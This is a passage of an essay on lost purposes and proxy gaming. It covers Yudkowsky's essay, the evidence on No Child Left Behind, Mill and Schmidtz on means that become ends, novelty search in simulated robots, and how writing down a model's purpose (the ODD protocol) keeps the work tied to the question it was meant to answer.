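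If a friend phones to say the shelf is empty, the value falls to −$2 and the driver stays at home. Opening the car door had only instrumental value, so the driver no longer has a reason to do it. Yudkowsky wrote that he seldom noticed people losing track of plans they had made themselves.

Organisations are different, he argued, because they can only reward what they can measure today and write into a contract. An employee paid a dollar for each car door they open has good reason to keep opening doors whether or not the shop has any chocolate. In this way, a group of sane people can do things that would look insane in one person.

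Yudkowsky's main example was American schools. Politicians want to look busy before the next election, and officials need progress they can report this year. The committees that buy textbooks never have to study from them, so they compare books by how many subjects each covers. Committees for successive grades don't coordinate, and publishers cram in everything. Teachers get through less than a quarter of the book, and the following year's teacher starts again. The children are the only people who will need the knowledge, and they can't vote, pay or sit on a committee. Yudkowsky concluded that every link between an action and its consequence loses some information and incentive.

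This could happen quickly. Suppose there is a chain of six measures, the first copying the original goal and each of the others copying the measure before it. Each copy adds some independent error and has a correlation of 0.9 with what it copies. The last measure then has a correlation of only 0.9⁶, or 0.53, with the goal. By the rule that applied to the clinic's rotas, someone who selects by the last measure gets about 28 percent of the apparent gain, compared with 81 percent if there were only one link.

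But the number of links can't be the whole explanation, because chocolate usually reaches the buyer even though it passes through farmers, shippers, factories and wholesalers who never meet that buyer. The buyer can taste it and switch brands, so a mistake anywhere along the way costs somebody money. Some of the essay's first readers likewise thought that the need for profit keeps companies to their purpose, but another replied that governments bail out companies they consider essential. Yudkowsky's account of schools fits this emphasis on financial loss quite well, since the children who suffer from a bad textbook have no way to make it cost anybody money.

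### Prayers, degrees, shoes and swords

The essay opens with Yudkowsky's memory of having to recite a Hebrew prayer when he was about five or six. He asked what it meant and was told that it would work whether or not he understood it. He dates his break with Judaism from that moment. One reader suggested that teachers often have pupils repeat words first and let them understand gradually. A teacher might also want a child to join in the community's worship, which the child can do straight away. We have only Yudkowsky's account, so it is hard to tell whether anyone had lost a purpose.

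In another example, a university student works hard at a compulsory course on 12th-century knitting patterns, planning to forget it after the exam. The student needs the course for a bachelor's degree, that degree for a master's, and the master's for a well-paid job. The course leads to the job just as the keys lead to the chocolate, so if anyone has lost sight of a purpose, it is the university or the employers, not the student.

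Yudkowsky also tells of a Soviet shoe factory that beat its quota by making many tiny shoes, and another that reported cut leather as finished shoes. He says their superiors didn't look closely because they had quotas of their own to report. He gives no source, and LessWrong's wiki page on *Goodhart's law* introduces the tiny shoes only as a "Soviet story". But Soviet factories did game their quotas. In 1959 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev complained that factories were making chandeliers as heavy as possible because planners counted their output in tons.

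His example from medicine needs more correction. Researchers usually call a result significant if chance alone would produce one at least as strong less than 5 percent of the time. Yudkowsky repeated a suggestion that most published medical findings are false, and blamed journals for requiring only this test. Suppose researchers test 1,000 treatments, of which 100 work. About 45 of the 900 useless ones will pass the test by luck. If the studies are big enough to detect 80 percent of the treatments that work, 45 of the 125 positive findings are false, or 36 percent. If the studies are small and detect only 20 percent, the figure is 69 percent. The best-known source for the suggestion, John Ioannidis's *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False* (2005), relies on calculations like these, not on a count of false findings. In 2014 the statisticians Leah Jager and Jeffrey Leek estimated that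 about 14 percent of results in leading medical journals were false, though other statisticians disputed their method.

Yudkowsky thought physics journals demanded a much stricter statistical threshold than medical journals, as if physicists remembered what their journals were for. Particle physicists do wait to announce a discovery until the odds of chance alone producing a result at least that strong are about one in 3.5 million, but this is not a rule for physics in general. One reader suggested a more mundane reason for strict thresholds: physicists run so many tests that they would otherwise announce false discoveries all the time.

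The last example comes from Miyamoto Musashi, a 17th-century Japanese swordsman, who taught that every parry, spring or touch must also cut the enemy in the same movement. Yudkowsky applied this to reasoning, where he said each step should advance the goal. He thought a fighter who learned the moves from someone else might not know their purpose, and so might miss the exceptions. A reader who practises medieval swordplay objected that a fighter mainly wants to stay alive, and that a parry which cuts nobody is sometimes the right move. Another experienced reader answered that anyone who hesitates between two aims will die. The first reader seems right on Yudkowsky's own terms, because cutting the enemy is only a means, and Musashi's rule stops being useful when following it gets the swordsman killed.

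### What the school tests did

Yudkowsky's main factual example was the No Child Left Behind Act, which President George W. Bush signed in January 2002. It required states to test pupils in reading and maths every year from third to eighth grade, and imposed increasingly severe penalties on schools that kept missing their targets. Yudkowsky thought it had driven out science and that schools now spent nearly all their time preparing for tests. He also vaguely remembered a school where the tests themselves took up 40 percent of class time.

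The figures on science come from a survey of the San Francisco Bay Area. According to Education Week's *The Status of Science Education in Bay Area Elementary Schools* (2007), 80 percent of teachers from kindergarten to fifth grade spent an hour or less a week on science, compared with 125 minutes in a national survey. Sixteen percent spent none, and a chart from the National Academies shows that the 80 percent includes them. The geology blog Clastic Detritus' *Status of science education in SF Bay Area elementary schools* (2007) adds that most teachers who taught no science worked at schools that had missed the Act's targets, which supports Yudkowsky's explanation.

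Elementary schools still spent little time on science four years later. Robelen (2011), in *Calif. Study Raises Alarm Over Elementary Science Education*, reports that 40 percent of elementary teachers across California taught it for an hour or less a week. The figure comes from WestEd's study. *High Hopes—Few Opportunities* attributes the lack of time to intense pressure to meet goals in maths and English. The two surveys covered different areas, so the lower figure doesn't show that time for science had increased.

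The claim about virtually all class time is much too strong. Dee and Jacob (2010), in *The Impact of No Child Left Behind on Students, Teachers, and Schools*, compared states that already had similar laws with states that did not, and found that the Act moved about 45 minutes a week into maths and English. Science and social studies lost roughly a seventh of their combined time, which had been a little under six hours a week. That loss is real, but on average too small to explain why Bay Area teachers fell more than an hour short of the national figure. Dee and Jacob also cite a 2001 survey in which 36 percent of elementary teachers in states with high-stakes tests spent more than 30 hours a year on test preparation. Thirty hours is about 3 percent of a school year. One reader calculated that pupils at the school where tests took up 40 percent of class time would have been sitting tests for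 over two hours every day.

To find out whether children had learned more, Dee and Jacob (2009) used a national test that carries no penalties for schools, which therefore have little reason to teach to it. Their paper, *The Impact of No Child Left Behind on Student Achievement*, estimates that by 2007 the Act had raised fourth-grade maths scores by 0.22 standard deviations, enough to lift an average pupil past about 9 percent of the others. They found no gain in reading, although most of the extra time had gone to English. One of Yudkowsky's readers had suggested a possible reason. Once children can decode words, their understanding of a text depends largely on what they already know about subjects such as science and history. Cutting those subjects to raise reading scores may therefore be a mistake even for a school that only wants higher scores.

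The gain in maths is open to dispute. The economist Helen Ladd (2017), in *No Child Left Behind*, points out that the biggest jump came in 2003, the Act's first year, which seems too early for it to have had much effect. Without that year, the gain is not statistically significant. Ladd also cites a study of 12 states, seven of which had lowered their proficiency standards by 2006, which raises pass rates even if students learn no more. A published reply, *The Potential and Limits of Federal Policy* (2017), accepts several of Ladd's criticisms but rejects the verdict that the Act was "deeply flawed".

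Researchers have also followed pupils into adult life, mostly pupils from similar state programmes before the Act. In *The Long-Run Effects of Consequential School Accountability*, Mansfield and Slichter (2021) found that each year under such a programme added about 0.02 years of schooling. If teachers had neglected everything except maths and reading, fewer of their pupils should have ended up in jobs that use science or creativity, but they found almost no sign of this. A job is only a rough guide to someone's skills, but the result is evidence against the idea that test preparation had replaced education.

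In Texas, whose system was in many ways the template for the Act, the same tests helped some low-scoring pupils and harmed others. Harvard Kennedy School describes a study in which pressure to avoid a low rating made low-scoring pupils more likely to finish a four-year degree and raised their earnings at 25. Where schools were close to a high rating, low scorers later earned less. The researchers attribute this partly to schools moving weak pupils into special education, which kept them out of the results. If 76 of a school's 100 pupils pass and it needs 80 percent, it can reach the target by teaching four more to pass or by excluding five who would fail.

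Yudkowsky feared in 2007 that many school systems were collapsing into "a state not much better than nothing", but their test scores were still rising. Donald (2026) reports in *U.S. student achievement was falling long before pandemic, study finds* that pupils gained more than two grade levels in maths between the early 1990s and 2013, and that scores then fell. The decline began soon after the Obama administration started to exempt states from parts of the No Child Left Behind Act in 2011. Schwartz (2026), in *The U.S. Is in a ‘Learning Recession.’ Is NCLB’s End to Blame?*, quotes Thomas Kane, one of the study's researchers, who compared the policy change to "turning off the smoke alarm". But social media were spreading among children in the same years, and Mahnken (2026) notes in *Anatomy of a ‘Learning Recession’* that the researchers acknowledge they have no firm evidence of the cause.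 The decline therefore doesn't establish that the tests had been holding scores up, but relaxing the requirements did not bring the improvement one would expect if the tests had mostly been wasting children's time.

The blogger nostalgebraist has raised a difficulty for all of these studies. Anyone who claims that pursuing a proxy made things worse needs a standard for "worse", and that standard will have Goodhart problems of its own. National test scores and earnings at 25 are proxies for a good education, but they are better evidence than the scores the Act rewarded because few schools had any reason to manipulate them.

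### A player who conquered the map

Yudkowsky's claim about individuals has been tested less than his claims about schools. In 2012 the LessWrong contributor OrphanWilde described playing *Romance of the Three Kingdoms*, a strategy game set in ancient China, with the aim of building one perfect city. Enemies kept attacking, and recruiting soldiers slowed the city's growth, so OrphanWilde decided to deal with the enemies first and ended up conquering the whole map. In the closing scene the people beg their new emperor to improve their lives, and he replies that he must first conquer the rest of Asia. OrphanWilde was outraged, then realised that they had followed exactly the same reasoning.

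OrphanWilde concluded that they had treated the territory as a single thing, so a threat to its border seemed to threaten all of it. On a square map of nine cities, eight are on the border, compared with only 36 on a map of a hundred. The original city would have been safe once the player held a ring of cities around it. But by then the player wanted to perfect every city they owned, and some would always be on a border until no enemies were left.

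This is one person losing track of a plan they made alone. It also suggests why the car door is a misleading example. A driver who gets a phone call about an empty shelf learns that the trip is pointless, but no message arrives when a city has become safe enough. Likewise, nothing alerted the clinic's modeller on the first afternoon that the staffing question was settled. OrphanWilde reports a similar habit at work, often spending a whole day on the "correct" fix for a technical fault that should have taken an hour.

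A single anecdote can't show how common this is, and enjoying the conquest of China in a game is reason enough to do it. But Yudkowsky said only that he rarely noticed people losing track of their own plans, and the player didn't notice either until the game made it obvious.

### Fundraisers who promote fundraisers

OrphanWilde's *Subsuming Purpose, Part 1* explains how an organisation could lose its purpose without any of its members changing their mind. In its example, the founder of a charity has two star employees. One cares about the cause and has no favourite way of serving it, while the other believes fundraising is the best way. The fundraiser does more good, because the money pays for everything else, so the founder sensibly chooses the fundraiser as successor. The fundraiser values other fundraisers' work and promotes them. Some colleagues who think the charity is neglecting its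 cause leave, which makes fundraisers a larger share of those who remain. Others protest, and if they lose, managers start to see such people as troublemakers and avoid hiring them.

OrphanWilde's general condition is that people who have a skill tend to believe it matters. As an invented example, suppose 80 percent of an organization's fundraisers believe fundraising matters most, and 20 percent of its other employees do. A director who believes this always picks a fundraiser as successor, and any other director does so half the time. Fundraisers then succeed 90 percent of the directors who were fundraisers and 60 percent of those who weren't. In the long run, about six in seven directors will be fundraisers, compared with one in two if every director chose impartially.

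That bias is strong, but a non-believer still becomes director now and then. The change becomes permanent if believers start choosing successors for their belief as well as their skill. Once one director does this, every later director will be a believer too. So the treatment of dissenters matters more to the argument than the first promotion does.

Merton had asked whether bureaucracies change people or select them, and this argument relies entirely on selection. One reader connected it with the novelist Jerry Pournelle's "iron law of bureaucracy", according to which people devoted to an organisation itself end up controlling it at the expense of those devoted to its goals. OrphanWilde suggests a way this could happen. Another reader asked why a fundraiser who still believes in the cause wouldn't notice when fundraising stopped being the best way to serve it. Some surely would, but the argument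 only requires that they notice later than other people. OrphanWilde gives no evidence from real charities that they do.

### Drift as the normal condition

Other writers in this circle came to see lost purposes as normal. In 2023 a contributor called devansh argued that people drift towards whatever their surroundings reward unless they make a constant effort not to. While advising a mentor on a problem, devansh had agreed that the mentor would snap her fingers at each helpful remark. Devansh soon caught themselves trying to earn snaps instead of solving the problem.

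Air travel was another of devansh's examples. Passengers say they want more legroom and fewer delays, but they mostly book the cheapest ticket on the list, so airlines leave everything they can out of the listed price. A $100 ticket with $60 of extra charges appears above a $140 ticket that includes everything. Passengers who know about the charges and still choose the basic ticket may care less about legroom than they say. The example works best for passengers who sort by listed price and end up paying $160 instead of $140.

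The snaps show how quickly a person can drift from their purpose, though devansh also noticed almost at once. The broader claim that everyone does this all the time goes well beyond such examples and is hard to test, because someone who believes it can always find some local reward behind whatever a person does.

*Don't Over-Optimize Things* (Cotton-Barratt, 2022) gives an example of a single instruction causing trouble. Alice, an executive, is going to be late for a meeting in a nearby city. She tells her assistant Bob, who is eager to impress, to get her there as fast as possible, and she expects him to choose between a taxi and a train.

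| Bob's plan | Journey time | What is wrong with it |
|---|---|---|
| Train | 100 minutes | Slower than a taxi |
| Taxi | 90 minutes | Nothing much |
| Helicopter from a helipad | 65 minutes | Very expensive |
| Driver who ignores the speed limit | 60 minutes | Illegal and dangerous |
| The same driver to the helipad, then the helicopter | 57 minutes | All of the above |
| Helicopter from the nearest patch of open land | Under 55 minutes | The owner may not have agreed |

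Bob's next idea is a private jet that takes off from the street, with a skydiving instructor to land Alice on the hotel roof. His plans get worse as he searches harder because Alice wanted more than speed but never mentioned the rest. Taxis and trains came to mind first because they are widely used, and they are widely used because they usually serve all of a traveller's wishes fairly well. Bob ignored that evidence when he looked past them for something faster.

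Cotton-Barratt thinks Bob should have spent more time thinking about what the trip was for, or else stopped at the first fairly good option. If every doubling of the time spent thinking about the purpose makes the rest of the work 10 percent better, the best share of time to spend on it is about 12 percent. The 10 percent figure is only an assumption, but the result suggests that a modest amount of reflection is worthwhile even when the returns are small. Hard optimising is still right when the purpose is clear, as in the final of a chess tournament with a large prize. One reader suggested that Alice could join the start of the meeting by video while travelling in a car that keeps to the speed limit. Bob would find that answer only by asking why she needed to be there.

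### Another purpose all along

The economist Robin Hanson wrote in reply to Yudkowsky's essay that an institution that seems to have lost its purpose may have had a different purpose. Schools, for example, may exist more to sort pupils by ability than to teach them. He explained that he meant a school's function in society, regardless of what its head teacher consciously intends.

On this view the course on medieval knitting could be useful even though it teaches students nothing. Suppose half of all job applicants are diligent and worth $60,000 a year to an employer, and the others are worth $40,000. Employers can't tell them apart, so they pay everyone $50,000. Diligent students would do the work to pass a tedious course for $5,000, but the others would want $25,000. If employers offer $60,000 to those who pass and $40,000 to those who don't, the $20,000 difference in the first year is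 enough to persuade only the diligent to take the course, so employers can tell exactly who is diligent by who passed.

But the applicants are worse off by $2,500 on average, the cost of the course spread over all of them. The sorting is worth it only if employers can use what they learn to produce at least that much more, perhaps by giving each person a more suitable job. An activity may therefore have a hidden function and still not be worthwhile. One reader made this point by saying that society could surely sort children without using up years of their lives. Others thought schools mainly look after children while their parents work, or that they serve several purposes, and that parents sincerely want their children to learn.

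Hanson's objection is a good reason to be careful before declaring a purpose lost. It could also explain why an institution survives reforms that should have fixed it. Taken too far, though, it would mean we could never say an institution had failed, because every institution succeeds at something an observer could call its purpose.

An early reader raised a different objection by comparing organisations to computer programs, which are full of bugs but still save far more work than they waste. Suppose a cobbler working alone makes 10 pairs of shoes a week, and a worker in a Soviet factory makes 100, of which 40 are too small for anyone. The factory worker still supplies six times as many usable shoes. Yudkowsky called complexity the worst threat to a complex civilisation, but listing lost purposes can't show that a simpler civilisation would do better. The same reader pointed out a limit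 to the comparison with software. Programmers can test a program many times a day, but it may take fifteen years to learn whether a change to a school system worked.

### Hating waste too much to see it

Yudkowsky ended the essay by saying that an exceptionally strong abhorrence of lost purposes had driven his life, and that he hoped other people could learn it. In 2011 another LessWrong contributor argued against trying to learn it. If noticing a lost purpose always feels bad, people will learn to stop noticing, except when the waste is too obvious to miss. Similarly, someone ashamed of being ignorant avoids finding out what they don't know. Curiosity works better than shame against ignorance because it makes the discovery pleasant, and the contributor hoped to find a similar feeling for lost purposes. Experienced programmers expect bugs in any large program and fix them without shame, and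 people could treat their own plans the same way.

This was an argument from introspection, and nobody seems to have tested it on lost purposes. But there is evidence that people avoid unwelcome news in other settings. Karlsson, Loewenstein and Seppi (2009) found that investors check their portfolios less often when markets are falling. A modeller who has spent three weeks on the car park has as much reason not to ask whether the car park could change the advice about the nurse. Abhorrence may do less harm to a critic of other people's institutions, who can discover a lost purpose without having wasted their own work.

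## When a means may rightly become an end

Some people who leave their original purpose end up with a better one, as Allport's student did after choosing a course for its convenient time. The philosopher John Stuart Mill went further and argued that some means ought to become ends.

### Mill's virtuous person and the miser

Mill, in *Utilitarianism* (1863), held that happiness is the only thing desirable as an end. He accepted that people also want other things for their own sake, including virtue, which seems to contradict this. In his account, nobody starts out wanting to be virtuous. A child might tell the truth only to avoid punishment. But after enough years of associating honesty with pleasure and lying with pain, a person can come to love honesty itself. Honesty is then part of their happiness, as music might be, and no longer just a means to it.

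Money can also change from a means into an end, and Simmel later treated it as the extreme case. Mill thought money was originally no more desirable than "any heap of glittering pebbles", but he didn't regard the love of it as a malfunction. He thought life would be poor if people could enjoy only what satisfied their primitive desires.

G. E. Moore objected in *Hedonism*, a chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903), that Mill had contradicted himself. If people want money for itself, pleasure isn't the only thing they want, and calling money part of happiness doesn't make it a pleasant feeling. Moore seems right, but his objection damages Mill's claim that only happiness is desirable, not Mill's description of how a means becomes an end.

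Mill distinguishes the virtuous person from the miser by their effect on others. He thinks people who love money, power or fame often harm those around them, whereas nothing makes a person more beneficial to others than a love of virtue. He would therefore tolerate the love of money until it did more harm than good, and encourage the love of virtue as strongly as possible.

Mill also wanted people to love virtue even when it brings none of its usual benefits. That seems uncomfortably close to the attitude of Merton's officials, who applied a rule even when it defeated its aim. Mill argued in defence that other people need to be able to rely on our conduct, and that only habit makes it reliable.

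Suppose someone faces 100 temptations to lie. In 95 of them the truth does one unit more good than a lie, and in the other five it does two units more harm. Always telling the truth achieves 95 − 10 = 85. A person who decides case by case, and judges correctly a share p of the time, achieves on average

95p − 10(1 − p)

which is higher than 85 only if p is above about 90 percent. People who stand to gain from a lie probably judge less well than that, and the sum leaves out the trust they would lose. The same reasoning can justify an official who never makes exceptions, provided that hard cases are rare. If 20 cases in 100 were exceptions, anyone who judged correctly more than two times in three would do better by deciding each case separately.

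Mill's test gives no reason to object to a miser who lives alone and harms nobody. But Mill wrote that such a person is made happy, "or thinks he would be made" happy, by possessing money, and expecting to be happy is different from being happy. A miser in a cold house with a full bank account may be mistaken that money makes him happy, and the effect on his neighbours won't reveal the mistake.

### Choosing something to live for

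In *Choosing Ends*, Schmidtz (2008) looks instead at what an end does for the person who adopts it. Theorists of rational choice usually take a person's ends as given and ask only whether the person chooses good means. Schmidtz thinks people can also choose ends rationally, because the reasons for choosing an end can differ from the reasons for pursuing it.

In Schmidtz's main example, a teenager called Kate wants a career but has no idea what she wants to do. Eventually she decides to become a surgeon. The decision achieves her aim of settling on a career, so she no longer has that aim to pursue, and she can come to care about surgery for its own sake. Schmidtz calls an aim of acquiring other aims "maieutic", from the Greek for midwifery.

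Schmidtz uses Kate's marriage to answer the suspicion that she still practises surgery only to have something to live for. If she had loved her husband only because she wanted someone to love, she would look for a replacement after his death, but people don't grieve like that. The argument is persuasive about marriage and probably applies to some careers too.

Schmidtz explains why people look for things to live for by appealing to the survival instinct. The will to survive weakens if there is nothing to survive for, so people who want to stay alive have a reason to find other ends. Survival is then useful for pursuing those ends. Schmidtz admits that this reasoning is circular, though each step is a factual claim that could be false. It also leaves open which ends to choose, because almost anything might give Kate a reason to get up.

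He suggests looking for ends that suit a person's talents, are difficult without being overwhelming, and lead other people to depend on them. People who build model ships would lose interest if a ship took only a moment to assemble. By these standards, a realistic simulation of the clinic is a rather good end, since it is hard and suits the modeller's skills. But that benefits the modeller, and the clinic's manager has no reason to pay for it.

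Being satisfied with an end is not enough either. Schmidtz describes a chess grand master who finds chess supremely important partly because his capacity to care about anything else is fading. If he tires of chess, he will have nothing left to care about. A student whose values have been captured by a ranking could be in the same position, even while delighted with every rise in the score. Schmidtz is cautious about judging such people from outside, with good reason: a footnote cites the mathematician Paul Erdős, who had no job, home or family but lived to 83 and published about 1,500 papers.

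### When everything has to be useful

People can also make the opposite mistake and allow themselves only one end. An early organiser in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited time and money, described doing this for several years. They had read that about $800 could save a child's life and estimated that they could raise that much in a couple of hours, so watching a film instead seemed to mean letting a child die.

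The organiser began working 12 to 14 hours a day, and gave up making art, seeing old friends and hoping for children. After a couple of years they were losing energy, and learned that even famously driven people make time for fun. They went back to films, poetry and dancing, but only to recover for work. While dancing to drums beside a lake, they wondered how to make it useful. None of it helped, and they spent most of 2018 to 2021 in a severe depression.

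They recovered after asking who had obliged them to help and realizing that nobody had. They wanted to help, much as they wanted music and friends, and they stopped treating their other wants as means to helping. *My Model Of EA Burnout* offers a similar explanation, that people burn out from serving the values they think they should have while neglecting the ones they do have.

These are personal accounts from a single community, and working such long hours with so little company might make anyone ill. Still, the calculation about the film was wrong even by its own standard, because an hour not spent on a film isn't always an hour of good work. Someone who works 90 hours a week for two years and then can't work for three averages 36 hours a week over the five years.

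At 20, Mill asked himself whether he would be happy if every reform he was working for came about at once, and realised that he wouldn't. He concluded in his *Autobiography* that people become happy only by aiming at something other than their own happiness. Schmidtz agrees, and says that a student who wants only to be happy has yet to find something to live for.

Another writer in the same movement defended thinking without a purpose. The writer noticed that newcomers who feared a catastrophe from AI dropped whatever interested them and urgently studied the subjects that others recommended. In a conversation the writer invented to illustrate this, one newcomer shows enthusiasm only when describing a video of an octopus.

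The essay argues that people can often sense that a question is worth thinking about before they can say why, so they lose good questions if they demand a justification for each one. They also understand an idea more deeply after playing with it. And people who follow their own curiosity look in different places, while those who follow the same reading list mostly repeat each other's work.

These reasons all suggest that play is useful, which is awkward for a defence of useless thinking. When the newcomer promises to have more fun with mathematics in order to learn it better, the writer protests that this isn't what having fun means. Schmidtz's distinction removes most of the difficulty, because a person can keep an afternoon free for play on the grounds that play tends to be useful, and then spend it thinking about octopuses because they are interesting.

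The essay relies on introspection and doesn't compare playful students with diligent ones. Experiments with simulated robots come closer to a test, although the robots had no curiosity.

### A search that ignored the exit

Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, bred simulated robots to find their way through a maze. Each robot had sensors for nearby walls and the direction of the exit, and a small neural network that turned the readings into movements. A program repeatedly selected the highest-scoring robots, made random changes to copies of their networks, and tested the copies.

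In one version, robots scored more for finishing closer to the exit. In the other, they scored more for finishing far from where other robots had finished, regardless of where the exit was. If a dozen robots had already got stuck in a corner, the next one there scored almost nothing. The first to finish in a new corridor scored well, even if the corridor led away from the exit. As a check, Lehman and Stanley also ran a version that selected robots at random.

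| Maze | Runs that solved it, rewarding closeness to the exit | Rewarding novelty | Selecting at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard | 3 of 40 | 39 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard, with two outer walls removed | 2 of 100 | 5 of 100 | Not reported |

The search for novelty was also about three times faster on the medium maze, needing an average of about 18,000 attempts, compared with 56,000. In a separate experiment, it produced two-legged robots that walked an average of 4.04 metres in 15 seconds, compared with 2.88 metres when the program rewarded distance.

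The hard maze has dead ends close to the exit, and the correct route first leads away from it. A robot stuck at a dead end therefore scores better than one partway along the correct route, so the program keeps breeding from stuck robots. Closeness to the exit was a bad proxy for progress through this maze. Lehman and Stanley describe novelty as a proxy too, for the intermediate steps a robot must master before it can reach the exit.

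Selecting for novelty stopped working well when the maze lost two outer walls, because robots could then score indefinitely by wandering to new places outside, which taught them nothing about getting through the maze. The difference between five successes and two could easily be luck. Other researchers found that, on a task with many more possible solutions, selecting for novelty alone was no better than selecting for success.

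Deciding what counts as new also takes prior knowledge of which features of behaviour matter to success, though not of how they matter, as Kistemaker and Whiteson (2011) point out in *Critical Factors in the Performance of Novelty Search*. Lehman and Stanley compared where robots finished, a sensible choice for a maze. When they instead treated two robots as alike if they finished equally far from the exit, only 11 of 40 runs succeeded.

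Lehman and Stanley warn against concluding that searching for novelty is better in general, and they suggest switching to an ordinary objective once a rough solution needs refining. But their closing advice, "To achieve your highest goals, you must be willing to abandon them", goes further than their experiments. They removed the goal from the scoring but didn't abandon it, because the program still checked whether each robot had reached the exit and stopped when one had. For people, the closest equivalent is to explore freely while somebody watches for anything useful.

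### Lorenz's borrowed equations

Around 1960, the meteorologist Edward Lorenz programmed a simplified model of the atmosphere with 12 equations at MIT, to test whether statistical methods could forecast weather as well as the laws of physics could. One day he restarted a run partway through by typing in numbers from a printout, which had rounded them to three decimal places. The new run followed the old one at first, but by the second simulated month the weather looked completely different. Lorenz now wanted to know whether anyone could forecast the weather far ahead at all.

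To study it he wanted a simpler system that behaved in the same way. His colleague Barry Saltzman had built a model of convection, the circulation of a fluid heated from below, with seven variables. In one of Saltzman's solutions four of the variables died away, while the other three kept fluctuating without ever repeating themselves. Lorenz kept those three and published the result in 1963 as *Deterministic Nonperiodic Flow*:

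dx/dt = 10(y − x)
dy/dt = x(28 − z) − y
dz/dt = xy − (8/3)z

Here x is the speed at which the fluid turns over, and y and z describe differences in its temperature. The equations contain nothing random, but two solutions that start very close together soon separate. Each tenfold improvement in the accuracy of the starting measurement extends a useful forecast by only about 2.5 units of time.

This is a poor description of convection. The number 28 stands for strong heating, and a real fluid heated that strongly moves in ways that three variables can't represent. But Lorenz needed only one simple example to show that a system can follow exact laws and still be unpredictable in practice. Meteorologists needed larger models to find out whether the atmosphere is such a system.

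Lorenz had a definite new question and removed everything that the question didn't need. His work is therefore a weak precedent for the car park in the clinic's model, although the car park could turn out to be useful too. People also remember Lorenz because his equations became famous, and his success doesn't show how often modellers hope to reuse a model and never do, because nobody keeps a list of those cases.

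### Three conditions for leaving a purpose

These cases suggest that a person who has left one purpose for another has a legitimate new end, and not a lost purpose, if three things are true:

- The person would endorse the new end on reflection.
- Nobody is still relying on the old purpose.
- The person does not present the work as serving the old purpose.

Lorenz meets all three, and so does Nguyen, who gave up climbing harder routes in order to climb more elegantly. The clinic's modeller does not, because the manager is still waiting for an answer about the nurse and believes that the car park is relevant to it.

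Endorsement is the hardest of these to check, because people reflect using the values they have at the time. The overworked organiser would have endorsed the 14-hour days while they lasted, and looked down on colleagues who cooked elaborate dinners. The chess master would likewise endorse chess. Endorsement means more if it survives a long break from the activity and the person can still say what was good about the things they gave up, though even then it may change again.

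The condition about reliance is too strict if it means that nobody may leave while anyone depends on them. Kate can give up surgery for the guitar, but she should first finish treating her patients or find them another surgeon. Being open about the change is not enough, because a surgeon who openly quits halfway through an operation deceives nobody but still abandons the patient. Similarly, theory for its own sake would have worried Box less if scientists had not turned to it for practical advice.

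Mill's argument shows that other people's reliance on us can also be a reason to treat a means as an end. Patients are safer with a nurse who feels it is wrong to skip handwashing, even on the many occasions when skipping it would make no difference.

Misdescribing the work can lead people to rely on it when nobody did before. Suppose the clinic has hired its second nurse and closed the project, and the modeller keeps improving the model's car park at home as a hobby. Nobody has reason to complain. But if the modeller then advertises the model as a proven tool for staffing decisions, the next clinic may rely on it.

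Research grants are a harder case. A biologist fascinated by octopuses may tell a funder that the work could help engineers design soft robots. It could, and the claim is honest if the biologist also says how unlikely that is. But a funder that pays only for practical benefits gives applicants a reason to exaggerate them. The defender of playful thinking similarly argued that people who must justify everything by its results have to lie about what they love or give it up.

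An end can meet all three conditions and still be a bad choice. A miser who lives alone, owes nothing and cheerfully admits to loving money for itself may well meet them. Nobody would have the right to stop him, but a friend might still advise him to spend some money on heating his home.

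## Ways to keep the purpose in view, and how well they work

The clinic's manager is paying for an answer and wants a more reliable way than a friend's advice to keep the modeller working on it. Modellers and organisations have tried many remedies. Researchers have tested a few, and the evidence for the rest is practitioners' experience. Almost any of them can become a ritual that people perform without benefit.

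### Writing the question down

The simplest remedy for a vague question is to write a precise one before building anything. Ecologists who simulate individual animals have made this part of the ODD protocol (Overview, Design concepts and Details), a standard format for describing models that dates from 2006. *The ODD Protocol for Describing Agent-Based and Other Simulation Models* (Grimm, Railsback and colleagues, 2020) sets out the current version, in which every description opens with an entry headed "Purpose and patterns".

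The purpose has to be specific enough for a reader to judge whether the model achieved it, and for the modeller to decide what to leave out. Grimm and colleagues warn against purposes such as to "explore" or "study" a system, which often mean that the modeller put some mechanisms together and looked at what happened. The patterns are observations that help show when the model is realistic enough for its purpose, so they give the modeller a reason to stop adding realism.

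The clinic's entry might read: "To find out whether one nurse or two will keep the average wait under 10 minutes when about 10 patients arrive an hour." A suitable pattern would be that waits get much longer on the busiest mornings, which the model can reproduce without including a car park.

The review *Approaches for Simulation Model Simplification* (van der Zee, 2017) recommends stating what the client hopes to achieve, by how much, and within what limits. For the clinic, these might be shorter waits, an average wait under 10 minutes, and a budget for at most one more nurse. Knowing the budget would have helped the modeller see that simulating the car park was of little use, because the manager couldn't afford to change it.

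Van der Zee also reports the objection that a model and its objectives are like the chicken and the egg. People often find out what they want to know by building something. The manager might learn from the first model that long waits occur only on Mondays, and then want to ask about Mondays. A written purpose doesn't prevent this, but somebody has to change the wording, so the manager can see that the question has changed.

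By November 2019, Google Scholar listed more than 2,200 citations of the original ODD protocol paper. But the share of papers using the format had grown significantly only in the life sciences, and Grimm and colleagues admit that some descriptions are "sloppy, incomplete". Citations also can't show whether writing down a purpose keeps a model small or makes its answers better. Testing that would require comparing similar projects with and without a written purpose. The case for writing one rests on experience and on the little time it takes, about an hour.

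A modeller who fills in the purpose entry last can state whatever purpose the finished model happens to serve. The protocol's supporting material makes this easy. Grimm and Ayllón (2020) provide a template with the words "The overall purpose of our model is" followed by a blank, and Railsback and Ayllón (2020) tell users that it is "good, not bad" to copy wording from the guidance. This advice is sensible, since readers and reviewers can navigate a uniform document more quickly. Copied wording does no harm if the modeller completes it with a real question. To make sure of that, a client can ask for the entry before the work starts and keep a dated copy.

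### Seven jobs for a model

Grimm and colleagues suggest choosing a general type of purpose before stating the specific one, and list seven examples.

| Type of purpose | A model of the clinic succeeds if |
|---|---|
| Prediction | It forecasts waits that nobody has seen yet, accurately enough to act on |
| Explanation | It shows how the clinic's way of working could have produced the recorded waits |
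| Description | It gives a faithful account of this clinic over a particular period |
| Theoretical exposition | It establishes how queues of this kind behave under many different assumptions |
| Illustration | It makes one idea clear, such as why patients queue for a nurse who is sometimes idle |
| Analogy | It gives people a useful way to think about something else, such as traffic |
| Social learning | It helps staff and patients reach a shared understanding of how the clinic works |

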